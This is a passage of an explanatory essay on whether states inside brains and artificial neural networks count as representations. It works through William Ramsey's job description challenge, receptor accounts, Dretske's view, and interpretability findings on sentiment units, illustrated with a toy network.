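# The job description challenge and anti-representationalist readings of neural networks

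## What "representation" means for a brain or a neural network

In neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. Explanations of the brain rely heavily on representations. Andrew Richmond, a philosopher of neuroscience, gives some standard examples: the brain supports navigation by representing spatial properties, and language by representing word meanings. Researchers describe the insides of artificial neural networks, the computing systems behind modern AI, in much the same terms. But the philosopher William Ramsey argues that many of the states described this way are only links in a causal chain, and anti-representationalists of various kinds would explain thought and behaviour with far fewer representations, or with none.

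*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gives a concrete example of what is in dispute. The researchers trained a network only to predict the next character in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network stored a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, one for each of its units. When the researchers ran film reviews from IMDB through it, the values of one unit fell into two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. The researchers then held the unit at 1 or -1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at -1, though the negative ones included some kind sentences.

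*Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, called what the system had learned "an excellent representation of sentiment". The experiments establish that the unit responds to positive reviews and affects what the network writes. "Represents" seems to add that the unit's value is about the review and could be wrong about it, and that the rest of the network relies on the value as being about the review. Or perhaps the word is just short for "responds and has effects".

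### A network small enough to check by hand

The technical vocabulary is easiest to learn on a toy. The following network is an invented illustration, and real ones contain millions or billions of numbers where this one has a handful. It takes a film review, counts the positive words (p) and the negative words (n), and computes one hidden unit, "hidden" because it lies between the input and the output:

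h = p - n

It then outputs the probability that the review is positive:

output = sigmoid(2h), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The review "Great cast, lovely music, dull script" has two positive words and one negative, so p = 2, n = 1 and h = 1, and the output is sigmoid(2), or 0.88.

The value h = 1 is an activation, a number that the network computes separately for each input. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. Here they are the 1 that multiplies p, the -1 that multiplies n and the 2 that multiplies h. In a real network, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in many small steps until the network does its task well. Real networks also have layers of units, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers.

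Researchers have two main ways of investigating a state like h. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the network's activations. The researcher collects activations for many texts, labels the texts, and fits the classifier to predict the labels. In the toy network, a probe that predicts "more positive words than negative" whenever h is above zero would never make a mistake. But the probe is not part of the network, so its success shows that the activations contain the information and does not establish whether the network uses it.

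The other way is an intervention, an experiment that changes an internal state and records the effect on the output. If we force h to -1 without changing the review, the output drops from 0.88 to 0.12. One kind of intervention, ablation, erases a state, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching copies a state from the network's run on one text into its run on another, and steering pushes a state up or down while the network runs.

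In large networks, the state of interest is often a direction rather than a single unit. If the activations of two units are plotted as a point on graph paper, a direction is a line across the paper, and the point's position along it is a weighted sum of the two activations. The same arithmetic works with thousands of units. The toy's h is an example, since it measures how far a review lies in the direction of more positive and fewer negative words. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for such a direction in language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They wrote short prompts in which someone praises or condemns a film, and five different methods for finding a sentiment direction gave similar answers. They then took positive and negative phrases from real film reviews and swapped their positions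 along one of these directions. In one model, the swap reversed the verdict 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

Probes and interventions do not always agree. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied eight directions associated with emotions such as joy and anger in two small language models. Probes given only a text's eight emotion scores could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 88.66% accuracy in one model and 90.70% in the other. Yet erasing the whole space spanned by those directions reduced the models' accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than erasing a random space with a comparable disturbance to the activations. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models may still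 use the erased information, since they may also carry it elsewhere. But these results show a large gap between what a probe can read and what an intervention can change, and a claim that a network "represents" sentiment could rest on either kind of result.

### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a pattern of activation. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it can be right or wrong about the world. Iwan Williams's 2024 essay for AI researchers, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, uses the example of a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

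In the toy network the vehicle, if there is one, is the value of h. The content is harder to settle. Perhaps h = 1 means that the text has more positive words than negative, that the review is favourable, or that the reviewer enjoyed the film. The formula fits all three. But h cannot stand for the number of positive words, because a review with five positive words and four negative ones also gives h = 1. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with certain cells in the visual cortex that respond where a bright patch borders a dark one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that one could take such a cell to represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small piece of visual texture.

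The choice matters because it affects what counts as misrepresentation, which occurs when a state has a content that is false of the thing it is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a horse that, in poor light, sets off the brain state that dogs normally set off. The state is wrong if it means "dog" but correct if it means "dog, or horse in poor light". Similarly, h cannot be wrong about the balance of positive and negative words if the counting is correct, but a sarcastic review could make it wrong about whether the reviewer enjoyed the film. The two formulas don't determine which of these contents h has, so anyone who wants to say that h has misrepresented a review needs a further reason for preferring one content to the other.

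Measuring how much information a state carries also can't distinguish correct representation from misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and who then reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. But its internal states depend on the visual stimulus as reliably as before, so a statistical measure of that dependence gives the same result with the glasses on or off.

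Vehicles can also be hard to identify, mostly for experimental reasons. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined the unit that Radford and colleagues found, which seems an obvious candidate. They found that removing the unit barely hurt a classifier's ability to label sentiment, and that the same classifier did better with 100 randomly chosen units than with that unit alone. These results are evidence about where an outside classifier can find the information, so they don't overturn the finding that fixing the unit changes what the network writes. But they make it doubtful that the unit is the network's only vehicle for sentiment.

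A single direction may not be the whole vehicle of a representation either. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write matched pairs of texts in which the same event, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, turns out well or badly. They then measured how the activations of three models differed within each pair. In each model, the differences shared a stable sentiment direction across pairs, but 83% to 91% of the length of the typical difference remained after the researchers subtracted that direction. Some of the remainder varied with the text's tone and intended audience. The vehicle of positive sentiment might therefore be the shared direction alone, or that direction together with some of the remainder.

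### Two senses of "feature"

Much of this discussion takes place in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, where researchers speak more often of features than of representations. Williams shows that they use "feature" both for something in the network and for something in the input. In an influential 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which makes a feature part of the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in the network's activation space.

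Williams attributes the confusion to the use of "feature" for both vehicle and content. "The positive-sentiment feature" may thus mean a quality of the review or the unit that responds to it. The confusion can easily be avoided by calling the first a "property of the input" and the second an "internal feature". This is somewhat useful in practice because the two senses belong to separate research questions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the question of what contents a model has learned to represent, such as whether a language model represents facts about real things or only patterns among words, from the question of which internal states carry those contents.

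Even the internal sense of "representation" covers several kinds of thing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions, the nodes of a circuit (a part of the network that produces some behaviour) and the elements of a learned dictionary (a large set of directions that a second network extracts from the first one's activations). They are alike in that a researcher can intervene on them.

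The field uses representational vocabulary from the start, before any particular finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes its subject as the study of a system's "internal representations and computations" and introduces features as "representational units" among the foundational concepts. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of some concept and is causally relevant to it. The 2017 experiments established both of these things about the sentiment unit. The definition does not include error. The survey also calls pixels "input features", so it uses the word in both senses. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which takes an approach closer to physics, likewise lists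 "hidden representations" among the things a theory of neural networks should describe, along with the training process, the final weights and the network's performance.

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" in what Landau and Keren call the engineering sense, where any way a model encodes its data internally counts as a representation, provided the model can compute something with it. On the most permissive usage that Baker and colleagues describe, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. In the stricter, philosophical sense, a state must also play the right kind of role in the system, and there must be some account of why it has one content and not another. Landau and Keren accept the engineering sense, but they object to arguments that start from measurements in that sense and end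 with claims about what models represent in the philosophical sense. Williams and colleagues suspect that even the loose usage relies on the stricter one, since people presumably call activation patterns representations because they assume the patterns encode something the system can use.

### Positions on the dispute

All parties agree on the arithmetic of the toy network but disagree about what it adds to say that h represents something. Missing data is also less likely to explain such disagreements about real networks than about brains because, as Simon and colleagues stress, researchers can record every weight and activation in a network.

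For a realist, h may have content that is true or false of the review whether or not anybody is trying to explain the network. According to *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), most work in neuroscience and cognitive science tacitly assumes realism, though it is not a consensus. Thomson and Piccinini argue for a strong form of realism in *Neural Representations Observed*, on which neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, so representations are as real as neurons. Ramsey is also a realist in *Defending Representation Realism*, though a realist can still hold that many of the states now called representations are not representations.

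Eliminativists say that the supposed representations do not exist. On this view, h is a number computed from a word count and used to produce an output, and a complete explanation needs to say nothing more about it. Deflationists accept that the vehicle exists but make a weaker claim about its content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe the philosopher Frances Egan's version, in which vehicles are real but have no substantive relation to what they supposedly represent. On her account, researchers describe h as "positive sentiment" because doing so helps them explain what the network does.

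One can also stay neutral about the word "representation". Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and do not all agree on a definition, use "internal state" for anything that may or may not turn out to be a representation. They leave researchers to decide how much more than this each project requires.

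## The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey asks what a state must do inside a brain or a machine to count as a representation. He calls answering this question the job description challenge and sets it out in the first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*.

Ramsey worries that researchers can hardly imagine a theory of the mind without representations any more. Suppose someone explains a mental capacity by a purely mechanical process. The process will have internal states that respond to particular inputs, and on one popular view those states represent the inputs. Many researchers would also say that the arrangement of parts that produces the capacity encodes the system's knowledge. By these standards, the mechanical theory is representational, and so is almost any other theory. Ramsey thinks "the brain uses representations" should be an interesting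 claim that could turn out to be false.

Ramsey compares representations to the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, solid spheres kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them in place, but he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey suspects that the same has happened in the study of the mind. Representations helped explain thinking in classical theories, which describe it as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Researchers then carried the idea over to neuroscience and to connectionist models, the networks of simple units from which today's artificial neural networks descend. He argues that the idea mostly explains nothing there.

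### Function and content

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, separates two questions that Ramsey wants to keep apart: what makes a state function as a representation, and what gives a representation its content.

Philosophers have offered many accounts of what gives a state its content. Some say that a state means whatever it reliably depends on, and others that its content comes from its evolutionary function or its relations to other states. Ramsey uses a compass to show why such accounts are not enough. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, which explains why it indicates north rather than something else. But someone could understand this dependence perfectly without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. The needle functions as a representation because it informs somebody about direction, which is a separate fact from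 its dependence on north.

The toy sentiment network illustrates the same point. If a state means whatever it reliably varies with, then h means the difference between the numbers of positive and negative words. If the output formula is changed from sigmoid(2h) to sigmoid(0 × h), the output is always 0.5 and h has no effect on anything. But h still varies with the word counts as before, so by this rule it has the same content. Restoring the 2 gives h an effect on the output, but Ramsey would still ask why having that effect makes h a representation.

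Ramsey thinks that scientists can put off the question about content but not the question about function. Suppose a biologist calls some structure in the body a pump, but explains its pumping by saying only that it absorbs a chemical and does nothing else. The biologist may be right about everything the structure does, but a structure that only absorbs is a sponge rather than a pump. In Ramsey's view, a psychologist who posits a representation but describes only a link in a causal chain has made a similar mistake.

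### What a good answer requires

An answer to the challenge has to connect with the everyday notion of representation, which covers beliefs and memories as well as maps and road signs. Ward calls this the Pre-Theoretic Constraint. Ramsey doesn't define the everyday notion, because he doubts that all these things share an essence and because existing definitions count too many things as representations. For instance, the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that his digestive system takes in a cold beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his earlier meal. Ramsey instead looks at what a state does and asks whether we would recognise it as representing, which he admits is a judgment call.

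The state's content must also matter to how the system uses the state. According to Sprevak's *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (2011), Ramsey's argument rests mainly on this requirement. A state can easily meet the weaker requirement of having both a content and some effects. In an example from Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation*, an opera singer sings meaningful words that break a glass, but the meaning probably has nothing to do with the breaking. Ramsey deliberately leaves open what kind of relevance he requires. On many theories, a state's content depends on things far away or long past, and it is hard to see how these could affect what the state causes here and now.

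Finally, the standard must be neither too weak nor too strong, which Ward calls the Goldilocks Constraint. If it is too weak, too many things count as representations. The immune system, for example, responds reliably to infections, but few people would say that its job is to represent them. The standard is too strong if it requires a reader who understands the representation, as maps and road signs ordinarily do. Such a reader would be a second mind inside the one we are trying to explain, and it would need representations of its own. Ramsey thinks that the philosopher Ruth Millikan comes close to this mistake. On one reading of her theory, a state represents something when another part of the system "consumes" it as a sign, but she doesn't sufficiently explain what consuming a sign amounts to inside a brain.

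Ramsey considers the objection that the challenge is impossible to meet, because a purely causal answer seems to leave representation out and any other answer seems to leave it mysterious. He replies that some causal accounts do make it clear why a state counts as a representation. He wants to know whether describing a system in representational terms explains something. He warns against asking instead whether such a description is possible or necessary, because both questions have trivial answers. The description is always possible, since even a rock can be said to believe that it should sit still, and it is never strictly necessary, because physics could in principle describe everything a system does.

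Ward notes that one can take up the challenge without being a realist. Someone who thinks of representation as only a useful way of describing a system can still ask what properties make the description useful. She also extends the challenge to states that direct behaviour, which Ramsey's examples mostly leave out. She regards the firing of a spinal nerve cell that makes a muscle contract as only a trigger. But a state of the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, can bring about grasping through different finger movements, depending on the object and the hand's starting position. Ward counts this state as a representation of grasping because describing it that way explains how the animal reliably gets the same result by different means. Under her test, having effects isn't enough to make a state a representation, but no inner reader is needed.

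### Representations as inputs and outputs

Ramsey accepts two kinds of representation, both of which he finds in classical theories. One is the internal model, a structure that a system uses as a stand-in for part of the world. The other is the input-output representation, a state that one part of a system passes to another during a larger task.

A program might work out the cost of an order by multiplying the quantity by the price and adding a delivery charge. For three items at £4 each with £5 delivery, a multiplication subroutine receives 3 and 4 and returns 12. An addition subroutine then receives 12 and 5 and returns 17. Physically, the subroutines handle only patterns of high and low voltage. If we write 1 for high and 0 for low, the multiplication subroutine turns 0011 and 0100 into 1100. To see this as a step in pricing the order, we have to read the patterns as binary numerals for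 three, four and twelve. If we read the digits in the opposite order, the subroutine turns 12 and 2 into 3, which doesn't help explain how the program prices the order.

The 12 is an interior representation that never appears on the customer's screen. It meets the challenge because we can't understand how the program divides up its task without taking the state to stand for a number. Ramsey's own example applies the same reasoning one level further down. A system might multiply 4 by 3 by repeated addition, so that 4 + 4 gives 8 and 8 + 4 gives 12. The 8 is the output of one addition and an input to the next. Grush (2008) explains, in a review also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, that we have to see these states as standing for values to see each component as performing its part of the computation.

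Ramsey rejects the usual reason for calling the symbols in classical theories representations. In the book's second chapter, *Representation in classical computational theories*, he argues that philosophers have merged those theories with everyday talk of beliefs, so that a symbol in a computer program looks like a belief in a person.

The toy sentiment network seems to have an input-output representation too, since h passes from one step of the calculation to the next. On Ramsey's criterion, h could therefore stand for the number p - n, though this would not show that it stands for the reviewer's opinion. It is harder to tell whether a trained network has such representations, since no programmer divided up its task. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, doubt that a task like recognising a face divides naturally into subtasks, as multiplication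 divides into additions. The subtasks may vary from person to person, or even from one occasion to the next. Researchers would have to study a particular network to find out whether it works in separable steps.

### The argument for elimination

Ramsey's argument that many supposed representations do not exist has four steps:

1. A state is a representation only if it functions as one, and this requires its content to matter to what it does.
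2. Connectionist models and much of neuroscience call states representations for one of two reasons. Either a state responds reliably to some condition (the receptor notion), or it helps to dispose the system to behave in the right way (the tacit notion).
3. Neither of these makes a state function as a representation. We can explain just as much by calling it a causal relay or a disposition.
4. So most of the states that these theories call representations are not representations.

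Sprevak notes that if Ramsey is right, research could continue in roughly the same way without the word "representation". The stronger conclusion that the mind has no representations also requires connectionism to be the correct theory of the mind. Everyday psychology explains what people do by their beliefs and desires, which are representations, so if the mind had no representations, it would have no beliefs or desires either.

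In a blog post, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Gualtiero Piccinini attributes this longer argument to Ramsey and disputes nearly every premise. He agrees that tacit representation is not genuine, but he thinks something like the receptor notion is the best foundation for a theory of representation. He also finds the claim "connectionism is right" too vague to support much. If it means only that neurons and their connections explain thought, almost everyone accepts it, and a brain made of neurons could still be organised to manipulate symbols.

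Ramsey replied in the comments that he does not endorse connectionism or any other particular theory. He claims only that if connectionist models of the sort he discusses are correct, then eliminativism follows. He added that one could instead reject those models because eliminativism seems crazy. He described himself as a defender of representationalism, trying to protect it from a "creeping deflationism" on which practically every system represents something.

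### Do connectionist models lack the right kind of representation?

Even the conditional claim faces a serious objection. Grush points out that Ramsey sorts theories both by kind of model and by kind of representation, as if each kind of model had its own kinds of representation. Ramsey's book covers internal models in its chapters on classical theories, and receptors and tacit representation in those on connectionism and neuroscience. But a classical system can have tacit representations, as Ramsey's own discussion shows. And models based on control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves, are quite unlike classical ones but use internal models. They contain an emulator, which predicts, for example, how an arm will move in response to a command. So the success of non-classical theories would not show that the brain lacks representations. Grush also expects different kinds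 of theory to succeed for different mental abilities, in which case the brain might use representations for some tasks and not others.

Sprevak makes a similar point about neuroscience. Researchers often explain successful behaviour by an inner model of the surroundings, and they take the cells that respond to edges or faces to be parts of that model. Even if responding reliably to edges is not enough to make a cell a representation, the cell might still count as one if it stands in for an edge when the system works out what is in front of it.

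Ramsey's partial reply, as Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez report it, is to acknowledge Grush's theory and one other non-classical theory built on internal models, but to regard such theories as exceptions. They answer that a theory's popularity is little evidence of whether its explanations are representational, which seems right. A single exception refutes the claim that non-classical systems cannot have representations. Ramsey can retreat to the weaker claim that most current theories give no good reason to posit them, which fits his insistence that he means only models of the sort he discusses. But that claim does not rule out h, or the unit that Radford and colleagues found, as a representation merely because it belongs to a neural network.

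Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez also challenge the history that Ramsey draws from his argument. On his account, the cognitive revolution of the 1950s replaced behaviourism, which explained behaviour largely without representations, with theories that depended on them. The move to connectionism is then a "revolution in reverse". They give two independent arguments against this history, either of which would undermine it.

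Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez first argue that connectionist networks can have the kind of representation that Ramsey accepts. They discuss a network that Geoffrey Hinton built in 1986, which learned facts about relationships in a family tree and could then work out others on which it had not been trained. They argue that the relations among its internal activation patterns mirror the relations among the family members, so the network contains a model of the family. Ramsey anticipates this sort of claim in his book. He says that neat groups of activation patterns reveal how a network represents things only if we already assume that its units are representations. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez reply that he is looking at the units one by one, whereas a model represents through the relations among its parts. Their reply is fair, but it does not show that the network relies on those relations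 when it answers.

The other argument is that classical theories also fail Ramsey's test. On this view, addition is part of multiplication only because of what people do when they calculate. If so, input-output representations depend on minds outside the system, which an answer to the challenge must avoid. This seems to me the weaker of the two arguments, since three fours would make twelve whatever anyone did. But the voltage patterns raise a related worry. Someone chose to let 0100 stand for four, and it isn't obvious that a brain or a trained network has anything to take that person's place.

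### Must a scientific notion answer to the everyday one?

Arguments of this form also depend on the initial description being correct. People once described whales as fish, and the discovery that whales are not fish did not show that there are no whales. Rupert similarly questions whether our everyday notion should decide what scientists can call a mental representation. He thinks scientists may stipulate what relation gives a state its content and then see whether models that use the relation explain intelligent behaviour. If they do, he does not think it matters that the relation lacks some feature we ordinarily associate with representation. He complains that Ramsey keeps criticising the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information on the ground that information ought to inform somebody. Dretske defined information mathematically, by how probable a condition in the world is when a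 given state is active, and his definition does not require that anybody be informed.

Ramsey had already answered a version of this objection in 2007. A medical researcher might announce that representations cause most diseases, and turn out to mean viruses and bacteria. Viruses and bacteria do explain the diseases, but not by representing anything. Ramsey concludes that a supposed representation must contribute to an explanation by representing something. People who posit representations also usually expect to explain some mistakes as the result of false ones, and they lose that explanation if they redefine the word so that representations can't be false.

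The disease example works against someone who would let "representation" mean anything, but Rupert does not go that far. He accepts that there must be "some principled connection" to ordinary use, and expects scientists to negotiate how close it should be as their theories develop. The remaining disagreement is over which ordinary features are essential. The possibility of error looks hard to give up, for the reason Ramsey gives. I see less reason to insist that a representation must inform someone, since Ramsey wants an account that works without a mind to be informed.

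Rupert proposes that a state that reliably carries information is a mental representation if it belongs to a system whose workings explain intelligent behaviour, if it helps guide behaviour towards the things it carries information about, and if its role depends on distinctively cognitive kinds of processing. One of his examples of such processing is backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights during training, so the states of many trained networks might qualify. If an engineer typed the same weights into a second network by hand, the two would respond identically to every input, but the copy's states might not count as mental representations because no such process gave them their role. Ramsey could reasonably ask what the training adds to the job that the states now do.

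Klein and Clutton, in *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, think the trouble lies partly in how people have understood the challenge. They distinguish esoteric semantics, the relation between a representation and the world, from exoteric semantics, the meaning a representation has within a computational framework. This gives three ways of looking to cognitive science for an answer. Two of them make the challenge trivial, because the answers they yield are uninteresting, and Klein and Clutton think the recent literature has concentrated on these. The third, more interesting way is to ask how the two kinds of semantics interact. In the toy network, this might mean asking how h's role as the number p - n in a calculation is connected with its relation to what a reviewer thought of a film. Klein and Clutton expect the answers to differ from case to case, and argue that cognitive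 science already meets the challenge in some cases.

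## Receptors: states that respond reliably to something

A receptor is a state that some condition reliably activates, the way an edge in view activates certain neurons. The receptor notion, as Ramsey calls it, holds that this reliable activation is enough for the state to represent the condition. In Sprevak's formulation, X represents Y if Y reliably causes X, or if X depends on Y by some law of nature. Ramsey (2007) argues in chapter 4, *The receptor notion and its problems*, that the study of the mind has no use for representations of this sort.

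The notion is common in neuroscience, where researchers often name a cell after whatever makes it fire most. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) mentions "bug detectors" in the frog's eye, edge and face detectors, and cells that respond when an animal is in a particular place. AI researchers who probe a network often reason the same way. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is a receptor for positive reviews, and Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature describes a receptor that also affects behaviour. The toy network's h is also a receptor for the balance of positive and negative words.

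Describing receptors as representations has a practical use. The firing of a cell in the visual cortex has many causes, including an edge in view, the light reaching the eye and signals from other cells. Chirimuuta argues in *Evaluating Neural Representations* that saying the cell "represents an edge" lets neuroscientists concentrate on the cause that matters for behaviour and skip the steps in between. She calls this a simplifying strategy and leaves open whether the cell really represents anything. Ramsey could agree that the strategy is useful, since his objection is to taking the description literally.

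### Why reliable response is not enough

Ramsey objects that far too many things pass the test. The immune system's antibodies respond reliably to microbes by binding to particular molecules on them, but we can explain how antibodies work without supposing that they stand for microbes. By the same test, rust would represent the presence of water and oxygen.

Morgan illustrates the point with taps. An automatic tap has an infrared sensor where an ordinary tap has a handle, and the sensor and the handle both just turn the water on. Saying that the sensor "recognises" a pair of hands adds nothing to the explanation of how the water comes on.

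Ramsey concludes that a receptor, considered only as a receptor, is a causal mediator that passes on the effect of an input to an output. For example, an edge makes a cell fire, and the firing affects other cells.

One could instead accept that all these things represent. Morgan reports that Millikan counts a flow of adrenaline as representing situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare the body for them. But Morgan sees no clear reason why preparing the body should be a more representational job than filtering the blood.

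### Dretske's recruitment condition

Dretske proposed a stricter version of the notion in 1988. On his account, a state represents a condition if the system recruited the state because it indicates that condition. The frog's bug detectors show how this is meant to work:

1. The cells fire when a small dark dot moves across the frog's view. Where frogs live, such dots are usually bugs, so the firing indicates a bug.
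2. The cells help to trigger a strike of the tongue.
3. Frogs with this arrangement catch more bugs, because the firing indicates bugs. Natural selection therefore preserves the arrangement. Learning during an animal's life can recruit a state in a similar way.
4. The cells now have the function of indicating bugs, so they represent bugs. If a moving pellet sets them off, they fail to perform this function and misrepresent the pellet as a bug.

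This account improves on the simple receptor notion. A broken window does not represent the stone that broke it, since nothing recruited the breakage for any purpose. The account also allows for error, because the cells' function is to indicate bugs, and they misrepresent when something else sets them off. It also gives content some role in explanation, as Ramsey requires, since the cells came to control the tongue because they indicate bugs.

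### The firing pin and the spark plug

Ramsey replies with two devices that seem to meet Dretske's conditions without representing anything. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the round. Gunmakers include the pin because it reliably links the trigger pull to the shot. In a car, a spark plug similarly links the accelerator pedal to the drive shaft. But nobody would say the pin represents the trigger or the plug represents the pedal.

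These examples are objections to the inference in step 4. Dretske assumes that if a system recruits a state because it responds reliably to a condition, the state has the job of representing that condition. Ramsey thinks the state may only have the job of responding to it. He can still accept that evolution recruits cells because of what they respond to. Sprevak notes that Ramsey challenges the receptor notion only as an account of what makes something a representation, not as an account of what a representation is about.

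Ramsey's example of a shade tree shows the difference. Someone might plant a tree where its shadow will fall in the right place at a certain time of day. This relies on the fact that the shadow depends on the sun's position, but only to provide shade. The shadow would serve to give information about the sun only if the person used it as a sundial.

Morgan answers that Ramsey overlooks part of Dretske's view. Dretske also requires the state to help produce movements whose success depends on the condition it indicates. A frog's strike succeeds only if there is a bug to catch, whereas someone who sits in the shade isn't using the shadow to guide their behaviour towards the sun.

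This may rule out the tree, but the firing pin is harder to rule out. A gun is meant to fire only when someone pulls the trigger, so whether the pin's effect is a success depends on the trigger. If someone drops the gun and it goes off, we would call the pin's movement a malfunction, but hardly a false representation of the trigger. Ramsey makes a closely related objection to Dretske, that a standard for working properly is not yet a standard for representing correctly.

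### Can a receptor still be a representation?

Sprevak accepts that Ramsey has shown that a state can meet Dretske's conditions without being a representation. But receptors may still be representations, provided something else makes them so. He suggests that the receptor notion supplies a state's content, while the state's wider role in explaining successful behaviour justifies calling it a representation. An edge detector, for example, could have this role as part of an inner model of the surroundings.

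Morgan makes the same logical point with fruit flies, which use temperature-sensitive cells to avoid extreme heat. These cells might also inform the fly where the heat is, just as a weather report can both inform someone about rain and help them decide whether to take an umbrella. Morgan admits that this gives no strong reason to think the cells are representations. It shows only that Ramsey's argument has not ruled out that they are.

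If the wider role matters, researchers have to find out what it is, and a cell's responses can be a poor guide. Morgan describes a network that Lehky and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded very much like the edge and line detectors of the visual cortex, but when the researchers analysed what these units did in the network, the units seemed to extract information about curvature. Someone who had looked only at their responses would probably have called them edge detectors. Sprevak's reply therefore saves the claim that some receptors are representations, but finding out which ones requires testing how a system uses them.

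Morgan's main argument is that receptors do not contrast with structural representations in the way Ramsey claims. Structural representations, such as maps, represent through relations among their parts or states that mirror relations in the thing represented. In a fly's temperature-sensitive cells, higher rates of activity correspond to higher temperatures, so the relations between a cell's states also mirror relations between temperatures. Even a car's oil light has two states that mirror two conditions of the oil. A fuel gauge makes finer distinctions than the light, but Morgan sees no reason why only the gauge should count as representing.

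Morgan compares Dretske's account with that of the psychologist Randy Gallistel, whose theory he considers the best version of structural representation. For Gallistel, a representation must mirror relations in the thing it represents, a causal connection must maintain the mirroring, and the mirroring must help guide behaviour towards that thing. Dretske already requires the causal connection and the role in guiding behaviour, and Morgan thinks any state that reliably varies with something mirrors it at least crudely. The daily clocks inside most animals satisfy both accounts. The "clock" of the Somalian cavefish, which evolved for millions of years without sunlight, satisfies neither because its 47-hour period tracks nothing outside the fish.

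This argument implies that even very simple systems have structural representations. Plants have daily clocks too, and Morgan concedes that such representations are not distinctively mental. He thinks that explaining memory and imagination requires a richer notion, which would cover states that an animal can use when the thing represented is absent. His argument could also be used against Ramsey's favoured kind of representation. The two positions of a firing pin mirror the two positions of a trigger, so if such simple mirroring is enough for structural representation, mirroring cannot be what separates a map from a causal mediator. Ramsey would need to find the difference in how systems use maps and simulations.

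In an undated manuscript, Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, defends the receptor notion as a description of what scientists actually do. Cognitive scientists don't say that firing pins represent anything, so he doubts that they follow the simple rule that Ramsey attributes to them. He suggests that they follow a rule with two conditions:

- The condition in the world regularly and reliably causes the state.
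- The state plays a functional role in a mechanism that produces the behaviour of an organism.

For Akagi, seeing something as an "organism" means attributing goals and behaviour to it, and believing that its behaviour promotes those goals and that it has mechanisms which produce the behaviour. The thing need not be alive. One of his examples is Herbert, a robot that wandered around an MIT laboratory collecting drink cans. People can easily think of Herbert as wanting cans, though perhaps less seriously than they think of a frog as wanting flies, and Akagi expects them to be correspondingly less sure that Herbert has representations.

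This excludes the firing pin, because we don't normally see guns as having goals of their own. It also seems to exclude antibodies, which belong to an organism but not to the mechanisms behind its behaviour. But it allows many causal mediators to count as representations, as Akagi accepts, provided they help produce an organism's behaviour. We can see a self-driving car with a petrol engine as an organism at least as easily as we can see Herbert as one. The car's spark plugs respond reliably to the computer's commands and help produce the car's movements, so by Akagi's rule they seem to represent those commands. This looks like the result that Ramsey meant his example to expose as absurd.

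Akagi also concedes that his account describes when scientists call something a representation, not what makes it one. He admits that there is little serious work on what should count as behaviour in cognitive science. This matters for neural networks because people readily attribute goals to a chatbot but seldom to a program that sorts reviews. If the same sentiment unit appeared in both, Akagi's rule might lead researchers to call it a representation only in the chatbot, even though it did the same thing in the program.

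### Does training recruit states?

Nobody designs the internal states of a large network individually, so a defender of Dretske has to argue that training gives them their functions. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

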